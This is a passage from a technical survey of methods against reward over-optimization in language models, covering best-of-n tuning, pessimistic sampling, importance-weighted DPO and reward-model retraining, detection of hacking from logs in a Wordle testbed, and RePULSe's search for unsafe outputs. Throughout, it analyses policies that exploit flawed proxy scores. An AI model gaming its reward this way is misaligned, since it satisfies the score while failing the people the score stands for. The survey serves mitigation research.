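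With β = 1 in the three-reply example, the method accepts 12 percent of ordinary replies, 41 percent of good ones and every exploit, and needs about seven draws per output. Rejection sampling from the KL tilt with the same β would need about 200 draws. A first batch without exploits would shift λ by only 0.006, but it would cause a much larger error in the normalising constant of the KL tilt, because exploits contribute a fifth of that constant.

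"Pessimism" comes from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets, where a cautious learner lowers estimates that few examples support. An inequality like the one in Laidlaw's proof explains why the chi-squared divergence has this effect. If ε² is the score's mean squared error under the base model, the average absolute error under q is at most ε·√(1 + χ²(q‖p0)). In the three-reply example, ε² is 0.121. For the KL tilt with β = 0.5, this upper limit and the actual average error are both 10.6 points.

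Huang and colleagues use this framework to bound what any method can guarantee. They compare a method's output with that of a better policy π* and define the coverage C as the average of π*/p0 over draws from π*, which is large when the base model seldom produces what π* produces. They prove that, for C ≥ 16, every method falls short of π* by at least ε·√C/4 in some cases. Their own method matches this limit up to a constant factor if β is about ε/√C.

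Best-of-n has a weaker worst-case guarantee. Increasing n makes a batch more likely to contain a good reply, which shrinks one part of the possible shortfall, but also more likely to contain an overrated one, which makes the other part grow as ε·√n. Even with the ideal n, the bound on the shortfall scales with ε^(2/3) instead of ε. At ε = 0.001, that is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. The difference disappears if no output is much more probable under π* than under the base model, so well-tuned best-of-n may be good enough in some applications.

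The practical advantage of InferenceTimePessimism is that β sets the strength of steering and N determines only how accurately the method samples its target, whereas n controls both in best-of-n. Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K mathematics problems with several base models and a reward model called OASST. Accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while under InferenceTimePessimism both accuracy and the proxy score levelled off. Choosing β still requires knowledge of ε and C, or trial and error against the true objective. A fixed target also only prevents accuracy from falling below the guaranteed level, so if a small N happens to do better than that, accuracy can still fall as N grows.

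### Choosing how strongly to select

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues at Harvard, keeps simple selection methods and looks for the setting that maximizes the true value. It explains over-optimization as a winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's worth. Likewise, the top-scoring reply in a large batch is more likely than a typical reply to have a score that is too high.

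For best-of-n, the peak follows from the earlier formula for V(n), which weights Q(u), the average true value at quantile u of the proxy score, by n·u^(n−1). Raising n slightly increases this weight where u is above exp(−1/n) and reduces it below. At n = 33 the dividing line is 0.97, so a further increase shifts selection from the lower 97 percent of outputs to the top 3 percent. The mean true value stops rising when this shift no longer brings a gain, which happens when

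∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

with u running from 0 to 1. In the three-reply example, the solution is n = 32.6, which matches the peak at n = 33.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the true value has at most one turning point is too broad, because it places no condition on how the true value varies with the proxy score. Suppose the top 0.1 percent of outputs by proxy score are all exploits, except for the highest-scoring 1 in 100,000 outputs, which have a true value of 10. The mean true value of best-of-n then rises to 1.7 near n = 33, falls to −4.2 at n = 3,000 and eventually climbs toward 10. Gui and colleagues prove a limit on the number of turning points that does allow for this case.

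Khalaf and colleagues apply the same idea to two other selection methods. Soft best-of-n draws n replies and picks one at random, with higher-scoring replies more likely. The strength of this preference is right when score quantile and true value have zero covariance among the selected replies. While the covariance is positive, a stronger preference still helps. Best-of-Poisson, which they propose, draws a random number of replies with a chosen average. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 of that of an exponential tilt with the same mean score. That tilt applies to score quantiles, not to the scores themselves, so Best-of-Poisson, like best-of-n, does not account for how far the proxy overrates a rare output.

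Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to quantiles and solves the equation for the chosen method. It doesn't use the language model's probabilities, but it does need true scores, once, for a representative sample of base-model outputs large enough to contain the errors that matter. In the three-reply example, about 3,000 draws are needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one exploit, and without one the algorithm would not limit n. Where human ratings are too expensive, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as judge. HedgeTune would then stop where the substitute's score peaks, and it would miss any error the substitute shares with the proxy.

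One controlled test used 60,000 replies to a single prompt and a proxy that was correct except in a top band of scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. When this band covered 5 percent of replies, soft best-of-n with the tuned setting had about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. Further tests used small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger "gold" reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Tuning found the peak wherever the gold score rose and then fell. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was not to select at all. Each of the 800 prompts had 12,600 replies with gold scores, or about 10 million replies, so these results don't show how well the method works with the few hundred or few thousand ratings that a designer might be able to collect.

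### Calibrated ensembles

If several scores have different flaws, combining them may do more than weakening one of them. In the three-reply example, the second score rates exploits at 0 and everything else correctly, so the average of the two scores gives exploits 3 points instead of 6. Under a KL tilt with β = 0.5, the share of exploits falls from 96 percent to 6 percent, and the mean true value rises from −4.75 to 1.31. If the second score had the same flaw as the first, averaging them would leave both figures unchanged.

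Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, 2026) learn how much weight to give each score. Their target is proportional to exp(ω₁s₁ + ω₂s₂ + …), where each s is either a reward or the output's log-probability under some language model. They sample candidates for a small set of prompts with known true scores, then adjust the weights ω by gradient ascent to maximize the selected candidates' average true score. The weights don't have to be positive or add up to one.

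Negative weights proved useful in an experiment by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino. They paired a vision-language model, which answers 63.4 percent of multiple-choice science questions correctly, with an artificial proxy that favours the right answer at a rate they set. They used 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 others for evaluation. When the proxy's rate is below 40 percent, roughly the level of random guessing, its calibrated weight becomes negative, because the answer it favours is then probably wrong. HedgeTune, which they treat as essentially a special case of their method with a fixed base model and no negative weights, would give such a proxy no weight.

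Another experiment combined four language models on GSM8K, again with 200 problems for calibration. The weighted ensemble usually selected correct answers more often than best-of-n did using any single model's probabilities or their unweighted sum. Part of the gain came from including a stronger model. When Gemma 3 1B generated the candidates, Phi-3.5 received by far the largest weight, and it solves 81.5 percent of the problems compared with Gemma's 43.7 percent. When Phi-3.5 generated the candidates, every method improved only slightly.

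Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino call the work a proof of concept and leave open how the method performs when the scores in an ensemble make similar errors. Their artificial proxy made errors at a steady rate, which 200 examples can reveal. But a rare exploit could be missing from the calibration set, and the weights would then reflect only how reliable the scores are on ordinary outputs.

### Importance ratios in preference training

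Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of replies, which usually come from its reference model. As training proceeds, the model's own replies become less like those in the dataset. The implicit penalty applies only to replies in the dataset, and lowering their probability can push the model toward replies that nobody has rated.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply the loss on each pair by an importance weight, q/p0 for the preferred reply times q/p0 for the rejected one, where q is the model in training. This makes the average over the old pairs match an average over pairs from the current model. It is the reverse of the weight in CbAS, which corrects draws from the proposal back to the base model. Products of such ratios can be enormous, so they cap the weight. (Their printed formula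 takes the larger of the weight and the cap, but the text makes clear that they mean the smaller.)

One experiment compared IS-DPO with other forms of DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model as the judge. With a weak penalty, β = 0.01, most alternatives peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then got worse. IS-DPO kept improving or held steady, and its KL divergence from the reference model settled at about 30. χPO, which adds a chi-squared term to the KL penalty, was the only other method that avoided the decline.

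IS-DPO avoids the decline by in effect stopping training, which is less reassuring than the result itself. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio q/p0 shrinks during training. If the model comes to give both replies in a pair a tenth of their original probability, the weight of that pair falls to a hundredth, and its updates fade. This limits how far the model moves, but the weights don't measure whether its new replies are any good, because the dataset has no ratings for them.

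IS-DPO's gains were modest on broader tests. With GPT-4 as the judge, IS-DPO's replies beat the dataset's chosen replies 74.0 percent of the time on a set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, compared with 71.1 percent for standard DPO and 67.2 percent for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, χPO scored 6.85 percent and IS-DPO scored 6.33 percent.

### Effective sample size as a warning

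A designer who can't measure the true value might at least monitor how far the sampler has moved from the base model. One way is to take draws from the base model, weight them by q/p0 so that they represent the steered model, and compute the effective sample size. As the number of draws grows, the effective sample size divided by the number of draws approaches 1/(1 + χ²(q‖p0)), so this ratio measures the chi-squared divergence. In the three-reply example, the ratio is 69 percent for the KL tilt with β = 2 and 2.4 percent with β = 1, where the true value has fallen below the base model's.

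However, a low share does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A model that always returned one reply with a base probability of 0.001 would have a share of 0.1 percent whether that reply was an exploit or an excellent reply. A small batch can also fail to show the collapse. With β = 0.5, a typical batch of 100 draws gives a share of about 14 percent, but the correct share is 0.1 percent.

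*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an exploratory experiment posted on the LessWrong forum in August 2026, tested the idea with a small language model that plays Wordle. Limiting the model to 156 words let the author compute exact probability ratios. The flawed proxy gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place, while the true score rewarded solving the puzzle quickly. The author recorded 2,000 games played by a sound policy that made 15 percent of its guesses at random, then reweighted them to represent several other policies.

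| Policy | Compared with the starting model | Effective share of games | Guesses the sound policy almost never makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different training | about the same | 0.64 | 5% |
| Degraded | proxy and true score lower | 0.12 | 12% |
| Improved | proxy and true score higher | 0.03 | 1% |
| Withdrawn exploiter | proxy higher, true score unchanged | 0.00 | 12% |
| Three confirmed exploiters | proxy higher, true score lower | 0.00 | 15–16% |

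The effective share fell sharply for every policy that exploited the proxy. However, it also fell below the author's warning level of 0.05 for the policy that had really improved, and stayed above that level for the degraded one. The fourth policy at first seemed to exploit the proxy, but two repeat runs showed no loss in true score. The last column separates the policies better, but the author noticed that pattern only after seeing the results, and it would fail if a model exploited the proxy with ordinary-looking guesses.

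The author then compared one exploiter with a harmless policy whose weights had similar variance, using six statistics, including the effective sample size. Several separated the two policies, but none met a preset criterion for detecting exploitation rather than just distance from the base model.

The evidence is limited because the experiment used one random seed, one flawed proxy and games of at most six guesses. Seven attempts to train an exploiter with reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the exploiters to imitate a scripted player. One of them solved 64.5 percent of puzzles, up from 53 percent for the starting model, but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took longer on some puzzles. Neither the effective sample size nor the share of puzzles solved could have identified it as an exploiter, so the author had to run the policy and measure its true score.

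## Retraining the score where the sampler now draws

A learned score is usually most reliable on outputs like those in its training data, but steering moves the sampler away from them. Distance penalties limit that movement. The alternative is to let the sampler move and retrain the score for the outputs it now produces, either by reweighting the old labels or by collecting new ones.

How much this helps depends on where the error comes from:

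score − true value = (score − labellers' average judgement) + (labellers' average judgement − true value).

The first bracket is fitting error. The score model learned from limited examples, so this error tends to grow when the sampler produces outputs that few labels cover. The second bracket is label error, which arises when the people or instruments supplying the labels measure something other than the true objective. Even a score that reproduced their judgements perfectly would contain this error.

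### Autofocusing

Protein and materials designers often have a fixed set of measurements and no budget for more. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2020) proposes autofocusing for this case, which adds a step to each round of a method such as CbAS. After refitting the search model q, the designer also refits the oracle on the original measurements with new weights.

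The weights come from a bound on the oracle's error. Let P(S∣x) be the oracle's probability that design x has the desired property S, and P*(S∣x) the true probability. The oracle gap is the average difference between them over the designs that the sampler now draws:

gap = E_q[ |P*(S∣x) − P(S∣x)| ].

If the gap is 0.1 and the oracle predicts that 60 percent of the current designs have the property, the true share lies between 50 and 70 percent.

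For each design, there is a true distribution of measurements y, written p*(y∣x), and the oracle's prediction of it, p(y∣x). Let ε be the average KL divergence between them, E_q[KL(p*(y∣x)‖p(y∣x))]. The gap is then at most √(ε/2), for the following reasons:

1. For any one design, the two distributions' probabilities of S differ by at most the total variation distance between them.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the square of that distance is at most half the KL divergence. The average squared difference is therefore at most ε/2.
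3. An average absolute difference never exceeds the square root of the average squared difference.

An ε of 0.02, for example, limits the gap to 0.1. As in the derivation of CbAS, minimising the divergence means maximising an average log-probability, here that of log p(y∣x) over the sampler's designs. Nobody has measured those designs, so Fannjiang and Listgarten use importance sampling with the designs that someone did measure. The retrained oracle maximises

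Σ w_i · log p(y_i∣x_i), with w_i = q(x_i)/p_train(x_i),

where p_train is the distribution of the measured designs.

The bound explains the weights but can't be used to certify a result, because ε depends on the unknown true distribution. Fannjiang and Listgarten acknowledge that it is not yet clear how to estimate the gap. Even a gap of 0.1 would be large for a rare property. If the oracle predicted the property in 1 percent of designs, the true share could be anything up to 11 percent.

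### What reweighting gains and costs

Reweighting is most useful when the score model is too simple to fit the true values everywhere. Suppose replies of one, two, three and four paragraphs have true values of 1, 2, 3 and 2, and the score is a straight line in the number of paragraphs. The designer has 1,000 correctly labelled replies, 330 of each shorter length and only 10 with four paragraphs. The best-fitting line rises by 0.94 per paragraph and gives four-paragraph replies a score of 3.9 instead of 2, so a steered sampler will write too many of them.

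Suppose the sampler now produces three-paragraph and four-paragraph replies equally often, and no others. Each label on a three-paragraph reply gets a weight of 0.5/0.33, or about 1.5, each label on a four-paragraph reply gets 0.5/0.01, or 50, and labels on replies of other lengths get zero. The new line gives three-paragraph replies a score of 3 and four-paragraph replies a score of 2, which is correct for everything the sampler now produces.

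But the effective sample size has fallen from 1,000 to 39, so with noisy labels the new line would be much less certain than the old one. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe this as trading bias for variance. They also give a confidence bound for the weighted estimate of the score's error. With 39 effective labels, the 95 percent margin is 72 percent of the largest possible error, so wide that the estimate is almost uninformative, though the bound is loose.

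The new line also gives one-paragraph replies a score of 5, although their true value is 1. The score was accurate for these replies before retraining, and a sampler that takes a large step on the new score will run into the error.

This example depends on the ten labelled four-paragraph replies. Without them, all the weight would fall on three-paragraph replies, and any slope would fit equally well. Weighting can't supply missing labels or correct wrong ones. If labellers had mistaken padding for substance and rated the four-paragraph replies at 4, the weight of 50 would have made the retrained score reproduce their mistake exactly.

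For CbAS with a pass-or-fail property, the effective number of labels is n·P(S), where n is the number of measurements and P(S) is the share of the training distribution that passes. If one design in 1,000 has the property, 17,000 measurements leave about 17 for refitting the oracle. If one in a million has it, there are usually none. Fannjiang and Listgarten reply that data-driven design has little hope in such cases anyway. But Brookes and colleagues consider the desired set exceedingly rare in almost all interesting problems, so autofocusing helps least in the problems where a learned proposal is most useful.

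### Tests on superconductors

In a one-dimensional test, Fannjiang and Listgarten centred the training data at 3 and placed the true function's highest peak at 7. Autofocusing moved CbAS closer to the peak. They varied the spread and noise in the data and repeated the test 50 times per setting. Autofocusing helped most when the data contained some information about the peak but did not cover it well. In other settings it made little difference, and on average it did no harm.

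The larger experiment was to design superconductors that work at high temperatures. As in the fluorescent-protein test of CbAS, a fitted model served as the ground truth. It was trained on 21,263 known materials. The oracle, an ensemble of three neural networks, was trained on 17,015 simulated materials modelled on the lower 80 percent of the data. Fannjiang and Listgarten ran six search methods ten times each, with and without autofocusing, and examined the 20 percent of each method's designs that the oracle rated highest. Each cell gives the result with a fixed oracle, then with autofocusing.

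| Search method | Median true temperature (kelvin) | Designs better than any training label | Rank correlation of oracle and truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CbAS | 51.5 → 76.4 | 0.11% → 3.78% | 0.05 → 0.56 |
| DbAS | 57.0 → 78.9 | 0.11% → 4.4% | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 → 71.4 | 0.05% → 1.60% | 0.92 → 0.65 |
| Feedback method | 49.2 → 64.2 | 0.14% → 0.86% | 0.09 → 0.49 |
| Cross-entropy method | 34.5 → 67.0 | 0.00% → 1.69% | −0.16 → 0.13 |
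| CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | 42.1 → 50.2 | 0.00% → 0.01% | 0.27 → 0.52 |

The median rose for all six methods, by more than chance would explain. The correlations were less consistent. With reward-weighted regression, the oracle became less accurate on the designs it was judging, and its typical error rose from 7.4 to 12.7 kelvin, yet the designs improved by 28 kelvin. The search probably moved to a region where designs were better but harder to predict. With DbAS, the retrained oracle still had almost no ability to rank the designs.

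Fannjiang and Listgarten used a milder correction in these runs than the theory prescribes. To control variance, they raised each weight to the power 0.2, which turns a weight of 1,000 into about 4. The set-up was also favourable, because the simulated training materials came from a normal distribution and they calculated the weights assuming one. The distribution of real materials would not follow a known formula, so errors in estimating p_train would carry over into the weights.

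### Reweighting preference labels

Reward models for language models usually learn from pairs of base-model replies in which labellers have chosen the better one. Training maximises the average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents OCRM, a method that reweights these pairs as the policy changes. OCRM weights each pair by the product of q/p0 for its two replies, as IS-DPO does, but uses the weights to retrain the score instead of the policy.

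Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the weighted reward model becomes as good on the current policy's replies as its architecture allows. An unweighted model generally falls short of this, however many labels it has. Their error bound is proportional to the largest weight, W, so keeping the bound constant takes roughly W² times as many labels. If the policy makes each of the 100 tokens in a pair 10 percent more likely, that pair has a weight of about 13,800, and W² is at least 190 million. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for text.

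OCRM alternates between training the policy on 100,000 generated replies and retraining the reward model on the original pairs. Each stage resets the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives the share of replies that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference replies, for two small base models. WPO is a weighted form of DPO, and RLP-SPG retrains the reward model on the policy's replies with machine-made labels.

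| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Chat, Pythia 1B | Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.8% | 31.6% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO | 62.9% | 80.5% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| RLP-SPG | 57.1% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6% | 89.6% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM has the best result in every column, by a wide margin on summaries and a narrow one on chat. Only the first column reports averages over several runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, OCRM won 70.4 percent of comparisons and PPO 57.0 percent.

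It is less clear that the importance weights produced these gains. In a separate single run, PPO scored 59.6 percent and OCRM scored 71.7 percent. PPO with the old reward model but a moving KL reference scored 67.5 percent, so the change of reference accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. That change does not correct the score, and it means the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to the base model.

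The weights were almost equal. Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, so no weight exceeded 1.002. A pair that had become 10⁴³ times less likely would still keep about 90 percent of its weight. They suggest that such an exponent roughly averages the probability ratios over tokens, but for two replies of 106 tokens, the longest in the chat task, averaging would take an exponent near 0.005. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 all beat PPO, with no trend among them. Retraining the reward model on equally weighted pairs would show how much the weights contribute. Weights without the small exponent worked in a two-dimensional toy problem, where OCRM came close to the best possible policy in three stages while PPO stalled.

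### New labels on the sampler's outputs

Labeling the sampler's new draws avoids the shortage of relevant data, because they include more of the exploits that show where the score is wrong. In the three-reply example, a designer would have to label about 20,000 draws from the base model to see 20 exploits. Once the sampler has moved to the tilted target with β = 1, exploits make up 19.8 percent of its output, so about 100 labels are enough.

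*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests this over four rounds. In each round, the current policy, a 410-million-parameter model, answers 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chooses the better reply. A much smaller reward model then trains on these choices, and PPO trains the policy on the new reward model. With a single round, the gold score turned sharply negative once the policy's KL divergence from the base model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even above that divergence, provided each round restarted the policy from the base model.

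Part of that improvement must come from where the labels are, because it appeared even when the reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 pairs, the same number as in round one. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although larger reward models narrowed the difference.

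The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. In every round, the distribution of proxy scores still drifted away from that of gold scores at large divergences. Better labels also did not fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four.

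Retraining a reward model on the sampler's outputs can also reinforce its errors instead of removing them. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses how this can happen when a policy treats each reward model as fixed and exploits that model's blind spots. In the paper's small-scale experiments, retraining was most likely to reinforce errors when the reward model was too simple to represent the true value.

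Pooling the old and new labels is a good policy only if the score model is flexible enough to use them all. Suppose the designer adds to the original 1,000 labels another 1,000 correct ones on the sampler's replies, half with three paragraphs and half with four. The slope of the straight-line score falls from 0.94 to 0.38 but stays positive, so the score still ranks four-paragraph replies above three-paragraph ones. A model that could represent a curve would fit all 2,000 labels.

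Gauthier and colleagues propose that the policy should take its effect on the next reward model into account. For a reward model trained with squared error, their formula gives each output an effective reward of

r(x) − k(x)·(r(x) − v(x)),

where v is the value that labellers assign and k measures how strongly retraining on x would shift the average score of the policy's outputs. If k is 0.5 for both kinds of reply, an exploit with score 6 and value −5 has an effective reward of 0.5, while a good reply keeps its 2. The policy then has no reason to prefer the exploit. Gauthier and colleagues turn an approximation of this into a training penalty, and report that it prevented collapse in controlled environments and with a 1-billion-parameter language model. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss has a single well-behaved minimum, which neural networks don't guarantee. The policy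 is also still maximising the score after retraining, not the true value, so it can exploit any error that retraining leaves in place.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Labels are expensive, so *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) selects cases to label where the reward model's scores conflict with the base policy's probabilities. Its method, SHF-CAS, samples several replies to each prompt and computes the rank agreement between their scores and their probabilities, which runs from −1 to 1. It also gives each reply a conflict score, the absolute difference between its standardised proxy score and its standardised log-probability. A reply two standard deviations above average in score and one below in log-probability has a conflict score of 3. Prompts with low agreement and a high average conflict score go to the labellers, and the new labels are used to refine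 the reward model before PPO begins.

Liu and colleagues tested a safety task and a helpfulness task. In the safety task, the base policy and the reward model were trained on different categories of harm, with one in common. Either a stronger reward model or GPT-4o replaced human labellers. The table gives results at the highest conflict threshold for each task. Lower gold scores mean safer replies in the safety column, while higher scores mean better replies in the helpfulness column.

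| Method | Safety (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, original reward model | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Same number of random labels, from GPT-4o | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| Labels chosen by conflict, from GPT-4o | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Choosing by conflict clearly beat choosing at random. Liu and colleagues also stress that higher thresholds gave better results with fewer labels, which they credit to better selection. But the random comparison also improved with fewer labels. On the safety task, its gold score went from 2.04 at the lowest threshold to −1.46 at the highest. Better selection can't explain an improvement when labels are chosen at random, so something else in the training must have contributed.

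The selection rule can miss two kinds of problem. First, it averages the conflict scores over all of a prompt's replies, so it can miss a single glaring exploit. If one of eight replies is an exploit and the other seven are alike, the exploit has a conflict score of 5.3 but the average is only 1.3, below every threshold in the safety experiments. Selecting individual replies would avoid this. The second problem is harder to fix. Liu and colleagues assume that replies on which the base policy and the reward model agree are low-risk, because the base policy is strong. If the base policy often flatters users and the reward model gives flattery high scores, the two agree, and no labeller sees the problem.

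### Expert labels and the errors that remain

Reducing label error requires more accurate labels, not just more labels. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (2025) considers fields such as medicine, education and law, where expert judgements are scarce but less reliable feedback is plentiful. It gives sufficient conditions for the less reliable feedback to provably reduce the number of expert labels needed to learn the true policy, and describes how to adapt language-model architectures to benefit from it.

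The three-reply example shows why some condition is needed. Each kind of reply has its own score, so an expert who labels one reply of each kind learns that replies scored 6 have a true value of −5, and can correct the whole score with three labels. Three are enough because the proxy has already sorted the replies into groups that each have a single true value. If the flaw instead gave exploits the same score as good replies, exploits would make up 1 percent of the replies with that score, and no correction based on the score alone could separate them from the good ones. The expert would need other information about each reply and many more labels.

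New labels help only partly if the labellers share the proxy's mistakes. If they rate exploits 3, which is lower than the old score but well above the true value of −5, perfect retraining gives exploits the same score as averaging did in the ensemble example. That score was a large improvement at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.25 exploits make up 35 percent of the tilted target and the mean true value is −0.49. More labels of the same kind would not change these figures.

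| Remedy | Fitting error | Label error |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting old labels | reduces it where old labels overlap with the sampler's outputs | leaves it, and can magnify mistakes in heavily weighted labels |
| New labels on the sampler's outputs | reduces it, including where no old labels exist | leaves it |
| New labels where score and base policy conflict | reduces it in those cases | leaves it |
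| Expert labels | reduces it, with fewer labels if the proxy is informative | reduces it to the experts' own errors |

The experiments with language models provide evidence mainly about fitting error, because a model supplied the labels and in most cases the same model judged the results, so its preferences counted as the truth. The runs that used GPT-4o for labels and a separate reward model as judge are a partial exception, and the new labels still helped in those runs. None of the experiments measured how far the labeller's judgements were from what people want.

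## Proposals trained to find unsafe outputs

A proposal can also search for outputs that a designer wants to avoid, such as abusive replies or programs that cheat a test. The designer can then train the model to produce them less often, or estimate how often it would produce them in use. Even very rare failures matter when many people use a model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

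Training a proposal to find low-scoring outputs instead of high-scoring ones changes which score errors do the most damage. When a proposal is trained toward high scores, people who inspect its samples can find exploits, the outputs whose scores are too high. When it is trained toward low scores, they can find harmless outputs whose scores are too low, but they will rarely see false negatives, because harmful outputs that are scored as safe are seldom sampled.

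### Training against the worst outputs

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it, which happens less often as training succeeds. In Shang and colleagues' simple policy-gradient model, if one bad output scores 5 points below average and all the others score about the same, the bad output's probability falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 in about 180 units of training time. The next tenfold reduction takes 1,800 units, and the one after that takes 18,000.

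RePULSe, which Zhao and colleagues presented in October 2025, adds a second language model that looks for bad outputs. This model is the proposal q, and its target is

σ(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−β·r(x)),

where p is the model in training. (Here β multiplies the score, so a larger β steers harder toward low scores.) One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw several replies to each prompt from q, and use them to move q closer to the target.
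2. Give the same replies self-normalised importance weights, based on p(x)·exp(−β·r(x))/q(x).
3. Draw a separate set of replies from p and score them, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. Update p to reduce the loss −E_p[r(x)] + α·E_σ[log p(x)].

The first term of the loss raises the average reward, the second lowers the probability of the outputs the proposal has found, and α sets the balance between them. In the simple model, the second term changes an output's logit at the rate −α·(σ(x) − p(x)). While the bad output makes up nearly all of the target, this rate is close to −α, however rare the output has become under p. With α = 1, each tenfold reduction in the output's probability then takes about 2.3 units of training time.

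The added loss does very little once the bad output is rare enough under p. If the bad output scores 10 points below the rest and β is 1, the target multiplies its odds by about 22,000. Its probability under the target is half when its probability under p is 1 in 22,000, but only 1 percent when it is 1 in 2.2 million under p. At that point the target is almost the same as p, so σ(x) − p(x) is close to zero. A larger β delays this but makes the importance weights more uneven.

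The target uses the current model p instead of the base model p0, so it changes as the model trains. In the steering loops described earlier, a moving reference lets score errors compound. Here it keeps the search on failures that the model still produces, whereas a target built on p0 would keep returning failures that training has already removed. Zhao and colleagues briefly tested a target built on p0 and a threshold target, which keeps only replies below a set score, and both did worse. They suspect that the threshold target gives the proposal nothing to learn from when no draw falls below the threshold.

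Zhao and colleagues train the proposal with a variant of contrastive twist learning, in the mass-covering direction, so that it produces as many kinds of bad output as possible. If it produced only one kind, the added loss would train away only that kind. The target would then shift toward the remaining kinds, but the proposal would have to discover them first. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this could be harder at larger scale, particularly for a model that produces few bad outputs to begin with.

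### Tests of RePULSe

In the first test, DistilGPT2, an early small language model, continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. A continuation counted as bad if it contained a token from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words. Because the continuations were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a bad one instead of estimating it from samples. Standard reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward.

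The two larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of ordinary ones and ones written to provoke bad replies.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of reward scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Score below which a reply counts as bad | −5 | −7 |
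| Test replies per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe draws two sets of replies per step, while the other methods draw one. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the model. It still offered a better trade-off between average reward, after a KL penalty, and the share of bad replies, though with the smaller model this advantage appeared only among settings that made bad replies rare. RePULSe also improved on a method that used the same added loss but drew its samples from the model itself, which suggests that the learned proposal produced at least part of the gain.

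The strong KL penalties in these tests favoured RePULSe. They allowed training to nearly converge within the available computing time, so the comparison methods gained little from their extra updates. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell far behind methods that had made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to overtake them with longer training, but lacked the computing resources to check.

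RePULSe also appeared to make the models more resistant to an automated attack, though this test used only ten prompts. The tests could not measure the one-in-a-million failures that motivate the method, because 10,000 replies are too few to estimate rates much below one in 10,000.

### Harm that the score does not flag

A more serious limitation of both larger tests is that the same reward model supplied the training reward, defined the proposal's target and determined which replies counted as bad in the evaluation. A harmful reply that it scored well would have been missed at every stage. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately set the thresholds low. From reading samples, they concluded that most replies below the thresholds were egregiously bad, while a higher threshold would have caught more nonsense and irrelevant text. They acknowledge that the low thresholds miss some bad replies. They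 also measured the average reward of the worst replies and reached similar conclusions, but this measure used the same reward model.

The earlier classifier example shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose training removes nine tenths of the flagged outputs, harmful and harmless alike.

| Outputs per 100,000 | Flagged | Flagged and harmful | Harmful but missed | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
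| Before training | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| After, missed harm unchanged | 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| After, missed harm tripled | 10 | 4 | 60 | 64 |

The evaluation would report a tenfold improvement in both cases, but harm falls by 60 percent in one and rises slightly in the other.

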